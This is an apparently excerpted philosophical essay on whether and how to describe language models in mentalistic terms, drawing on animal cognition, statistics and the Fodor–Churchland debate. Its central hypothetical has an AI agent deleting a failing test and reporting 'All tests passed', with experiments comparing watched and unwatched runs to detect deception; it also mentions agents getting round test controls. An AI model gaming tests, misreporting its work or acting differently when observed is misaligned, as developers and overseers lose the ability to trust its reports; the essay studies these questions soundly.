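Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, proposes a different starting point. In the map editor of the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, he built a tiny neural network in which a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. It learned the logical function AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. He also proved that the game can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can, including a language model. The model would give the same replies as on an ordinary computer, but people watching the goats would be much less inclined to call it empathetic.

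De Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, criticises research that assumes an answer to whether models have human-like traits, and takes no position on the question himself. According to IBM (2026), 57 per cent of the hundreds of papers he examined began by assuming such traits, and 77 per cent of the papers that set out to study them concluded that models had them.

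These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Under the classification instructions, any paper that asked whether models have a trait, such as musical talent, counted as assuming that they do, even if it only raised the question. The 77 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the traits are real. Suppose researchers run 100 studies and the trait is present in 60 of them. Their tests detect it in 90 per cent of those 60 and wrongly report it in 20 per cent of the other 40, which gives 54 + 8 = 62 positive results. If they publish all of these but only half of the 38 negative results, 62 of the 81 published studies are positive, or 77 per cent. The figure would also be 77 per cent if none of the traits were real and the tests wrongly reported them in 62 per cent of the studies.

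De Wynter also argues that experiments can't settle the question if they start by assuming that the traits do or don't exist. Summarised Essays' *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026) explains that he considers a positive result circular, because the experimenter assumed what it seems to show, and a negative result uninformative, because either the hypothesis or the experiment might be wrong.

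The first point is right about an experiment that could only have come out one way. But an experimenter can assume that some computer programs could track beliefs without assuming that this one does, and the program may then fail the test. The second point also applies to physics, where, as Duhem argued, every experiment relies on a whole group of theories. Physicists deal with this by testing their instruments separately, and AI researchers can use controls for the same purpose.

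The goat thought experiment doesn't clearly favour deflation either. It shows that speed and presentation affect how human a system seems, so we have good reason to distrust first impressions. But a commenter on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) drew a different lesson from it, that if a program is conscious in a data centre, it is still conscious when it runs extremely slowly on something else. We can't tell from the thought experiment whether the chat window makes us overestimate how much of a mind a model has or the goats make us underestimate it.

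De Wynter recommends a "null assumption", under which researchers measure a model's behaviour without treating it as evidence for or against human-like traits. Animal researchers have tried a very similar approach.

### What happened when researchers tried this with animals

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched Tony lift the latch by accident and then gradually get better at it, but a visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

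Morgan denied that simplicity is a reliable sign of truth, although people often treat his canon as a preference for simple explanations. He pointed out that the simplest account of an animal is often that it thinks as we do. He later added that researchers may explain an animal's behavior by a higher faculty if they have independent evidence that the animal has it. So the canon puts the burden of proof on whoever ascribes the higher faculty, and independent evidence can meet that burden.

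The psychologist Donald Hebb reported in 1946 that staff at the Yerkes laboratories had spent two years trying to describe the temperaments of their chimpanzees without anthropomorphic words. They produced an almost endless list of specific acts in which they could find no order. When they used words for emotions and attitudes instead, they could quickly describe what was distinctive about each animal, and newcomers could use the descriptions to handle the chimpanzees more safely.

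This is a serious problem for a strict version of de Wynter's null assumption. A complete record of an AI agent's commands might be as unhelpful as the list at Yerkes. But Hebb's evidence is about the usefulness of words like "hostile". He said they were a practical guide to behaviour, whatever they seemed to imply about consciousness, and a keeper can benefit from knowing that a chimpanzee is "hostile to strangers" without knowing what it feels.

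Others thought this caution had become a bias. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) quotes the ethologist Robert Hinde, who wrote in 1982 that "fear of anthropomorphism has caused ethologists to reject many interesting phenomena". In 1999 the primatologist Frans de Waal called this attitude "anthropodenial", a refusal in advance to see human-like traits in animals that have them. One of his examples was calling a kiss between chimpanzees "mouth-to-mouth contact". He argued that when closely related species behave alike, they probably do so for similar reasons, because otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways.

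### Which hypothesis should have to be disproved?

The same dispute arises in statistics. Researchers usually choose a null hypothesis and keep it unless their results would be very surprising if it were true. In a made-up example, a chimpanzee sees where a person is looking and then has to choose which of two cups contains food. It chooses correctly in 7 of 10 trials.

| Null hypothesis | Expected success rate | Chance of a result at least this far from it, in the direction of the rival | Verdict at the usual 5% threshold |
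|---|---|---|---|
| The chimpanzee is guessing | 50% | 17% (7 or more correct) | Keep the null |
| The chimpanzee can follow a gaze | 80% | 32% (7 or fewer correct) | Keep the null |

The same result is consistent with both hypotheses, so a researcher who reports only that they did not reject the null has mostly reported which hypothesis they chose as the null. More trials would distinguish the two hypotheses, but researchers often have few animals and little time.

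The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss (2014) coined "anthropectomy" for the mistake of denying human-like traits to animals that have them. They found that researchers sometimes favour this mistake over the opposite one, but argued that the statistical method doesn't require this. Irina Mikhalevich (2015) argued that the habit of choosing the simplest hypothesis as the null leads researchers to underestimate animals, and recommended choosing the best-supported hypothesis instead.

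If we apply Mikhalevich's proposal to language models, the default depends on the trait. Given the experiments with "Texas" and "spider", the assumption that Claude represents some unspoken steps when answering simple two-step questions is now better supported than the assumption that it only matches words. There is no comparable evidence that a model is afraid, so the better default is still that it learned to write about fear from people.

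### Anthropocentric bias

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways to underrate a language model by using people as the standard. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of it, even if something else caused the failure. An example is concluding that a model can't count because it miscounts the r's in "strawberry".

The other, which Grzankowski and colleagues quote, is to assume that a model's method can't be general if it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate of the sum with a last digit taken from a memorised table. Someone who denies that this is addition because schoolchildren carry the one has confused the ability to add with the human way of adding. The method may still fail on longer sums, but researchers have to test the model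 on them to find out.

A sceptic may describe models by default as lacking whatever people have. This default tends to be hard to correct, because the sceptic takes a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability and dismisses a success as a trick, and either judgement can be mistaken. An enthusiast can be biased in the opposite direction in much the same way, by counting each success as evidence of understanding and blaming each failure on the test.

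### Where the comparison with animals fails

De Waal's argument from shared ancestry doesn't apply to language models. A chimpanzee that comforts a friend resembles us partly because we inherited the behaviour from the same ancestors, whereas a chatbot's comforting words resemble ours because it learned from what people wrote. This doesn't rule out similar processes inside the chatbot, but the resemblance alone is much weaker evidence of them than it is in a chimpanzee.

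Unlike Washoe, language models have been trained on millions of pages about birds and water. When a model produces a striking phrase, researchers therefore have to ask whether it appeared in the training text. In this respect, a deflationary default is more reasonable for models than for chimpanzees.

Another difference counts against such a default. Morgan's canon depends on a scale from lower to higher faculties, which Morgan based on evolution. Nobody has a comparable scale for language models, which may solve difficult mathematical problems and then fail an easy question about spelling. It isn't obvious which of their abilities should count as "lower", so we can't always use the canon to identify the cautious explanation.

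Researchers can also test models in ways that would be impossible with chimpanzees. They can run the same model thousands of times, remove one sentence from its instructions, or change an internal representation and see what happens. The default should matter less when it is easier to find out what is true. Summerfield and colleagues also note that apes didn't become noticeably cleverer during the research, whereas AI systems improve every few months, so a long study with every possible control may come out too late to be useful. They grant that releasing findings early is sometimes right but think the field has favoured speed too much.

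### What does each mistake cost?

Courts presume innocence largely because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The right default description of a language model may similarly depend on which mistake does more harm.

Suppose someone must decide whether to treat a system as having a certain goal, and p is the probability that it has the goal. If a correct decision costs nothing, then

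expected cost of ascribing the goal = (1 − p) × (cost of wrongly ascribing it)

expected cost of denying the goal = p × (cost of wrongly denying it)

Ascribing the goal is the better bet when the first figure is lower than the second, which happens when

p > (cost of wrongly ascribing) / (cost of wrongly ascribing + cost of wrongly denying)

If wrongly ascribing the goal costs 1 and wrongly denying it costs 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If the costs are the other way round, it is 4/5, or 0.8. At a probability of 0.3, the two cases lead to opposite decisions:

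| | Safety monitoring | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly ascribing the goal | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of wrongly denying the goal | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of ascribing, if p = 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Expected cost of denying, if p = 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Better bet | Ascribe | Deny |

An engineer monitoring an agent for safety might need to judge whether it has the goal of getting round the controls on a test. If the engineer wrongly suspects that it does, the company wastes some time on an investigation, but if the engineer wrongly dismisses the possibility, the agent may break into somebody else's servers. So it is sensible to act on the suspicion even when it is probably false.

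For a companion chatbot, the goal might be to make the user happy. A lonely person who wrongly believes that the chatbot has this goal may trust its advice, spend a lot of money on it or neglect other people. Someone who wrongly doubts it loses comparatively little. Wrongly denying the goal would do more harm if the chatbot could itself suffer from being treated as an object. If that harm rose to 4, both mistakes would be equally harmful and the threshold would be 0.5.

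The answer also depends on which goal people attribute to the model. "It wants to keep me talking" is a mentalistic description too, but a user who believes it may be more careful. Engineers who look only for sabotage may miss an agent that is just trying to satisfy a scorer.

The calculation is about how to act and doesn't change the evidence. Summerfield and colleagues consider the argument that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of it. They reject this argument because they think adjusting the assessment of evidence to the stakes encourages groupthink and could damage the field's credibility. An engineer can respect their objection by investigating the agent while reporting the probability as 0.3. A journalist who writes "the agent wanted to escape" because the risk is serious has mistaken a reason for caution for evidence of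 what the agent wanted.

The formula also omits the option of withholding judgement. Suppose treating the question as open costs 0.5 whatever the truth is, perhaps because it requires extra checks. With the safety costs, the best option is then to deny the goal if the probability that the system has it is below 0.125, to withhold judgement between 0.125 and 0.5, and to ascribe the goal above 0.5. Someone who puts the probability at 0.3 should therefore keep the question open, but AP's sentence about what AI systems do not want treats it as closed.

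### The opposite default

Grzankowski and colleagues defend the opposite presumption, which they call "Ascribe Mentality, Absent Defeaters". They argue that if a system seems to have a mind, we should take it to have one until somebody produces a defeater, which is a reason to think that appearances are misleading.

The paper borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992). If you had written to a pen pal all your life, you would not need to meet them to conclude that they had a mind. It would be arbitrary to drop that conclusion only because the pen pal turned out to be a machine. Chatbots discuss many subjects coherently, so the paper concludes that, without a special reason for doubt, only chauvinism would lead us to deny them minds at the outset.

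One objection is that people's habit of seeing minds is unreliable, as ELIZA showed. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that everyone who thinks language models have minds might be mistaken. But they think everyday usage is evidence of what words such as "belief" mean, and that a theory which departs from it needs to justify doing so. For example, scientists decided that kelp isn't a plant, but the ordinary use of "plant" helped them work out which group of organisms they were trying to define. De Wynter treats researchers' habit of writing about what models know or believe as a flaw in the research, whereas Grzankowski and colleagues treat much the same habit as part of the reason for taking such descriptions seriously.

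Another objection is that their account of belief may be wrong. They propose to start with undemanding mental states, such as belief in Jerry Fodor's sense, which is roughly an internal state that represents something and has the effects that beliefs usually have. If human belief requires more than this, a model that meets the definition might not have beliefs. They reply that it would still have a real but simpler mental state, which they call an "F-belief". To a critic, this may look like winning the argument by changing the meaning of "belief". They answer that the definition isn't arbitrary and picks out a genuine kind of mental state, which is plausible but is part of what deflationists dispute.

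In this modest form, the presumption matters less than its name suggests. Researchers can test whether a model has an internal state that represents Texas and affects its answers. They have done so, and with the results in hand, it hardly matters which side had the burden of proof. Consciousness is much harder to test for, and Grzankowski and colleagues are less confident in applying the presumption there, because they think attributing consciousness requires more support than everyday habits of speech can provide.

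The pen-pal example also predates machines that learned to write from enormous numbers of other people's letters. If a pen pal had learned that way, a lifetime of correspondence could still show that they knew a lot about Texas, but it would be much weaker evidence that they missed you.

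## Can any description of model behaviour avoid taking sides?

A description can avoid taking sides without being free of theory, as long as it leaves open the question in dispute. Two people who disagree about whether a language model can lie may still agree that it deleted a file, even though "deleted" and "file" both rest on a good deal of theory about computers.

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a program with 12 tests. After the agent's changes, 11 tests pass and one still fails. The agent deletes the failing test, runs the remaining 11 and reports, "All tests passed." The developer assumes the bug is gone. One colleague says the agent lied, and another says it just produced likely text.

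### Fodor and Churchland on neutral observation

In *Observation Reconsidered*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) defended neutral observation against Hanson, Kuhn and others who held that people's theories affect what they see. He claimed that two people with the same senses and perceptual psychology will generally observe the same things, however much their theories differ. His main evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People still see one line as longer even when they know that the lines are equal, or how the illusion works. Fodor accepted that seeing involves inference, since the visual system has to work out the shapes of solid objects from flat images on the retina. But he thought this inference draws on only a small stock of assumptions, which doesn't include scientific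 theories.

He applied the same idea to language. He argued that a listener can observe that someone has uttered a sentence containing the word "the", because the mechanism that decodes speech contains a grammar. But the listener has to infer from other knowledge that the speaker uttered it "with the intention of deceiving John". By this standard, the developer observes the words "All tests passed", while the colleague who says that the agent lied is making an inference, as is a colleague who says that it had no intention of deceiving anyone.

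The philosopher Paul Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, answered that people can agree on an observation without its being neutral. He counted an observation as neutral only if its truth doesn't depend on any general assumption about the world. If everyone's visual system makes the same assumption, everyone will agree, but the assumption may still be false. He imagined a community whose members all believe in caloric, the fluid that hot bodies supposedly contain. When they touch a simmering kettle, they immediately judge that its caloric pressure is high, just as we would judge that it is hot. If they rest one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, its caloric pressure seems low to one hand and high to the other, even when they know why. A philosopher in this community could copy Fodor's argument and conclude that judgements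 about caloric pressure are neutral, although caloric doesn't exist.

Churchland also argued that a description unconnected to any theory would be useless, "a wheel that turns nothing". Words in a report get at least part of their meaning from beliefs that connect them to other things. The sentence "the test failed" would be useless if nothing followed from it, for instance about whether the program works.

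In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor denied that he had ever promised freedom from bias. He accepted that the assumptions behind perception bias it, but argued that they leave it "neutral with respect to almost all theoretical disputes". There may even be enough neutral observation for people to discover their perceptual biases and correct for them, as someone does by measuring the two lines with a ruler. About caloric, he replied that his claim was about whether beliefs change people's experiences, not whether they change people's descriptions of them.

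Ishida and Tsugita, in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, separate the dispute about perceptual judgement from the one about perceptual experience. Judgement matters more for language models, because people argue over words such as "lied", not over how a transcript looks. Churchland seems right that no useful wording is free of assumptions, but Fodor is right that people don't need wording that neutral to settle a dispute.

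### Neutral between two hypotheses

A description is neutral between two hypotheses if its correct use doesn't depend on which of them is true. It doesn't have to be free of all theory, and can rest on other assumptions that might turn out to be false. "The agent deleted a test" assumes that the log is accurate and that removing a file from a folder counts as deleting it. The two colleagues can accept both assumptions and still disagree about whether the agent lied.

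This kind of neutrality depends on the dispute. If someone suspects that another employee deleted the test and altered the log, "the agent deleted a test" takes a side. Fodor made a similar point about scientists' use of the word "observed". Psychologists say they observe people's reaction times because they take for granted that the clock works. Once somebody suspects the clock is broken, it becomes an open question whether the psychologists observed any reaction times.

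A neutral description can also be strong evidence for one side. Suppose the log shows that before deleting the test, the agent looked up whether reviewers are notified when a file disappears. Both colleagues can accept this description, but it is evidence that the agent was trying to deceive. "The model output tokens" is equally neutral but, as with the Sally story, doesn't support either side.

### One run and many runs

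Bogen and Woodward argued in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) that the debate about observation had overlooked a difference between data and phenomena. Data are the particular records an experiment produces. Phenomena are the more stable facts that scientists use data to learn about, and they are what theories usually explain.

Their example is the melting point of lead. In one method, an experimenter heats a little powdered lead in a thin tube with a temperature sensor fixed to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The readings vary slightly because there is always a small gap between the sensor and the lead, and because the experimenter can't spot the exact moment when melting starts. If the errors are small, independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the average is a good estimate of the melting point, which is about 327°C and need not match any single reading.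 A theory of how lead atoms hold together can explain why lead melts at about 327°C, but not why one particular reading was slightly higher.

The log of the agent's run is data in this sense. To find a phenomenon, an investigator could run the agent on the same task 100 times. Suppose it deletes the failing test and leaves this out of its report in 30 of them. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would typically vary by chance, is

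√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

so the investigator can report a rate of 30 per cent, give or take about 5 points. This claim assumes that the runs were independent and that nothing about the set-up distorted them, but both colleagues can accept it.

It also changes what there is to explain. A good theory of the agent should explain why it deletes failing tests in roughly 30 per cent of runs rather than none. The theory may be unable to explain why this happened in the 17th run and not the 18th, since the software picks tokens partly at random. People who argue about whether an agent lied on one occasion may be asking for an explanation of a single run.

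Much of the evidence about a model isn't in the form of sentences. *Observations, theories and the evolution of the human spirit* (1992) starts from the dispute between Fodor and Churchland and objects that both sides think of evidence as perceptions, or reports of them, with the structure of sentences. A saved copy of the project folder with one file missing contains no claim, so it can't presuppose a theory. People introduce theory when they decide what to record, and again when they describe what the record contains.

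### Five descriptions of the deleted test

The following descriptions of the agent's behaviour could all be correct. They differ in what they assume and in what they lead us to expect if the developer tells the agent beforehand that a reviewer will see any deleted file.

| Description | What it assumes | What it leaves out | What it predicts if the agent is told that the deletion will be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
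| **Log:** the agent removed a test file, then output "All tests passed" | The log is accurate and these are the lines that matter | Why it happened | Nothing |
| **Token probabilities:** the model gave a fairly high probability to the delete command and then to the report | Somebody recorded the probabilities correctly | What the command did and what the report was about | Nothing, unless someone runs the model again with the new sentence |
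| **Operational definition:** the run counts as an "unreported test removal" | The definition covers the cases that matter | The reason for the removal | Nothing, but it specifies what to count |
| **Function:** the output would mislead a reader | Readers will take "all tests" to mean the original 12 | How the output came about | The report will mislead fewer people, whether or not the agent changes what it does |
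| **Lie:** the agent said something it represented as false in order to deceive the developer | The agent represents the facts and aims to give the developer a false belief | The training and computation behind this | The agent will delete the test less often, admit to it or find a less visible method |

Even a full log, which seems the safest description, might run to thousands of lines, so people will quote extracts. Someone who suspects a lie will quote the deletion followed by the report. Someone else may quote a line near the top in which the developer asked the agent to remove any tests that no longer applied. Both extracts are accurate, but each makes a different explanation look obvious.

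Token probabilities are more useful than they seem, because anyone who has the model can add the sentence about the reviewer and calculate the new probabilities. The probability of the delete command might fall from 0.3 to 0.06. This lets us find out what the model will do without a theory of why. But we can't tell from the original probabilities what the new ones will be, so to predict the change without running the model again, we need a hypothesis about what the model is responding to.

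An operational definition specifies which observable results count as an instance of something. Here, a run could count as an unreported test removal if the agent deletes a test that failed the last time it ran and doesn't mention the deletion in its final message. Two people who apply this definition should get the same total. But the definition includes an agent that removed an obsolete test and forgot to say so, and it misses one that rewrote the test so that it could never fail. If the investigator calls the same measurement "deception", a reader will take a result of 30 per cent as the rate at which the agent tries to deceive people, although the definition doesn't require any intent to deceive.

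"Function" can mean just an effect, but it often means an effect that explains why something exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping is why animals have hearts. Suppose that during training the agent got higher scores for reports that convinced a grader, including some misleading ones. Its reports might then have the function of misleading readers, even if the agent represents nothing about readers. If so, the agent could well keep writing misleading reports when told that a reviewer will see the deletion, unless training had also punished it for deletions that somebody noticed.

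To call the agent's report a lie, we have to assume that "all tests" meant all 12. The 11 tests that still existed passed, so the report was arguably true, and a person who said the same thing might argue that they had misled the developer without lying. "The agent tried to deceive the developer" avoids that assumption but still assumes that the agent had an aim.

### Testing the prediction

Suppose the investigator runs the agent another 100 times with the sentence about the reviewer, and unreported deletions fall from 30 to 6. The difference of 24 points has a standard error of about 5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An attempt to deceive would explain the drop, since the agent would have little reason to hide something the reader will see anyway.

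However, the sentence may also have suggested to the agent that the developer disapproved of deleting tests, and an agent that simply follows instructions would then delete fewer of them. To separate these explanations, the investigator could forbid deleting tests in every run, but tell the agent in half of the runs that a reviewer will see any deletion and in the other half that nobody will. An obedient agent should behave much the same in both. If it deletes the test in 20 per cent of the unwatched runs and 2 per cent of the watched ones, obedience alone doesn't explain the difference.

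Even this result wouldn't prove an intention to deceive, because the agent may have learned that deletions lower its score when someone notices them, without representing what the developer will believe. The investigator would need a further test, such as one where a reviewer will see the deletion but can't affect the score.

The experiment uses theory-laden descriptions to decide what to test and neutral ones to record the result. Nobody would think of mentioning a reviewer without a hypothesis about deception, or at least about punishment. But the investigator counts deleted files, and people who hold either hypothesis will get the same count. Fodor thought scientific agreement required something close to this. Scientists with different theories can often agree on which experiment would help decide between them and how to describe the result. Boyd, in *Evidence Enriched*, likewise argues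 that the same evidence can constrain competing theories.

### The intentional stance

Some proposals let us use words such as "believe" without accepting everything those words imply about people. On the original task, a very short script that deletes any failing test and then prints "All tests passed" could produce the same output as the agent.

Daniel Dennett proposes adopting the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. For example, if the agent wants a report of success and believes that one test is preventing it, deleting that test makes sense. Grzankowski and colleagues summarise Dennett's view as holding that ascribing mental states is justified if it has predictive power.

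The usual objection is that this ascribes beliefs too widely, perhaps even to chess computers and simple chatbots. We can predict the script's behaviour at least as well by reading its few lines of code as by saying that it wants all the tests to pass and believes that deleting the failing one will achieve this. The intentional stance would also mislead us, because a script that wanted to look successful should behave differently when a reviewer is watching, and this one can't. A defender of Dennett can therefore exclude the script by ascribing beliefs and desires only where doing so lets us predict something that we couldn't predict from a simpler description. The chess computer is harder to exclude, as the Stockfish example showed.

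Whether the intentional stance is neutral depends on what someone claims for it. As practical advice about prediction, it leaves open what is inside the agent, so a deflationist can follow it. But Dennett also holds that having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way, a theory of mind that many philosophers reject. If an enormous table listed a suitable reply to every possible message, we could predict its replies by treating it as a believer. Yet nothing in the table would represent a failing test, and someone who thinks that beliefs are internal states would say that it believes nothing.

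### F-beliefs

Grzankowski and colleagues define an "F-belief", named after Fodor, as an internal state with the usual effects of a belief, so the enormous table would have none. The agent has the F-belief that a test is failing only if it has a state that represents the failure and leads it to behave accordingly, for instance by editing the code and by answering correctly when someone asks which test fails.

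Researchers could look for such a state with a probe and then change it, as they did when they replaced "Texas" with "California" in Claude. If the agent then stopped trying to repair the code and no longer deleted the test, they would have good evidence that it had been using the state. The script also stores the word "failed" next to one test, but this has only one effect on what the script does. It can't help the script answer a question or try a different repair. The stored word probably has too few effects to count as an F-belief, although the definition doesn't specify how many of the normal effects a state must have.

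Grzankowski and colleagues claim that we may say a model has beliefs if it meets the conditions of some plausible account of belief, as long as we make clear that this is the sense we mean. They also consider the stronger claim that this undemanding account is the correct one, but then they would have to show that it is. The weaker claim is open to the objection that it is trivial. If "belief" just means whatever meets certain conditions, then a model that meets them has beliefs by definition, and we seem to learn nothing new by saying so.

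They answer that an F-belief is still a genuine mental state. The charge also leaves out the empirical part of the claim. An experiment could show that a particular agent has no state that represents the failing test, so it isn't true by definition that the agent has one.

But their answer takes a side, because a deflationist can accept the results of such an experiment and still deny that the state is mental. We could stay neutral between this deflationist and Grzankowski and colleagues only by saying no more than that the agent has a state that represents the test as failing and affects what it does. Even this takes a side if the dispute is about whether anything inside a language model represents the world.

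### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief, whether or not the system really has it. Quasi-desires work the same way. These terms keep the useful part of the intentional stance but drop the claim that being interpretable in this way is enough for genuine belief.

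The term "quasi-belief" is neutral on the question it was designed for, whether models have beliefs. People who think models have beliefs can say that the agent has a quasi-belief that the test fails, and so can people who think models have none. But the definition is about behaviour, so even the enormous table would have quasi-beliefs, and attributing one to the agent can't settle whether it represents the failing test internally.

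To ascribe a quasi-belief, we also have to assume that the behaviour is consistent enough to interpret. Suppose the agent deletes the test and, when asked about the result, says in half of the runs that the test passed and in the other half that it failed. There might then be no single quasi-belief that fits. Two interpretations may also fit equally well, for instance that the agent quasi-wants to please the developer or that it quasi-wants a high score. Many readers will also take "quasi" to mean "not really", which is the deflationist's answer and so not neutral.

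### Giving rival descriptions side by side

A report can also avoid choosing a word by printing the rival descriptions together. It could say that the agent deleted the failing test and wrote that all tests had passed. It could then add that the agent may have been trying to deceive the developer, or may instead have learned to report success without taking the reader into account.

This format shows the disagreement, but the writer still has to decide which descriptions to include. The example leaves out the possibility that the agent thought the test was obsolete. Giving two descriptions equal space may also suggest that they are equally well supported. If the agent deletes tests only when told that nobody is watching, a report that presents both descriptions as equally likely misrepresents the evidence.

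In his reply to Fodor, Churchland imagined someone who has mastered two competing theories and can see the world in terms of either, but still doesn't know which to choose. This illustrates another limit of side-by-side descriptions, which help people understand each other but don't show who is right. They are more useful if each comes with a prediction, so that a reader knows what result would count against it.

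### If every description is theory-laden, is the charge empty?

If Churchland is right that every description presupposes some theory, someone who prefers "it just produced likely text" might reply that calling the phrase theory-laden is no criticism. Bogen and Woodward make a similar point about measuring the melting point of lead by averaging thermometer readings. Someone could call the average theory-laden, but they doubt that this would be illuminating. Experimenters want to know how reliable the average is and which errors might affect it, and they can't learn either from the label.

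Descriptions of model behaviour differ in how many assumptions they make, whether those assumptions can be tested, and whether they matter to the question at hand. Calling a phrase theory-laden is not a sufficient objection, because it doesn't address these differences.

Assumptions are hard to count, because we can usually split one into several. But we can compare two descriptions when one contains everything in the other and adds something. For example, a developer might be 99 per cent sure that an agent deleted a test and reported success, and think there is a 40 per cent chance that it did so to deceive.

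| Description | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the test and reported success | 0.99 |
| It did this, and it was trying to deceive the developer | 0.40 |
| It did this, and it was not trying to deceive the developer | 0.59 |

"It tried to deceive me" is more likely to be false than the plain record. So is "it just produced likely text", if the speaker uses "just" to rule out deception. In this example, the "just" sentence has a probability of at most 0.59, and less if the speaker also means to rule out every other goal or belief. People often treat it as being as safe as the record, but it adds a claim to the record that competes with the claim of deception. It is still more likely to be true than the claim of deception here, but that doesn't make it neutral.

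Some assumptions are also much easier to test than others. The developer can check the log against a backup. Researchers can test whether the agent represents the failing test, but this takes more work and the results may be hard to interpret. No experiment can test a definition of intention, whether it excludes all machines or is broad enough to include even the script.

Extra assumptions aren't always a fault, because they can make a description more informative. Churchland gives the example of a listener who has learned to hear sounds as frequencies. If a passing car's hum drops from 262 to 220 cycles per second, this listener can work out that the car is travelling at about 65 miles per hour. Someone who only hears the pitch fall makes fewer assumptions but learns less. Similarly, "The agent was trying to deceive me" includes a prediction about the reviewer that isn't in the log.

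Which assumptions matter depends on what the developer has to decide. A developer deciding whether to release the program only needs to know that the agent deleted a failing test, not whether it lied. But to decide whether the agent can work unsupervised, the developer has to predict what it will do when nobody is checking, and can't do that from the log of one run without some hypothesis about why the agent deleted the test.
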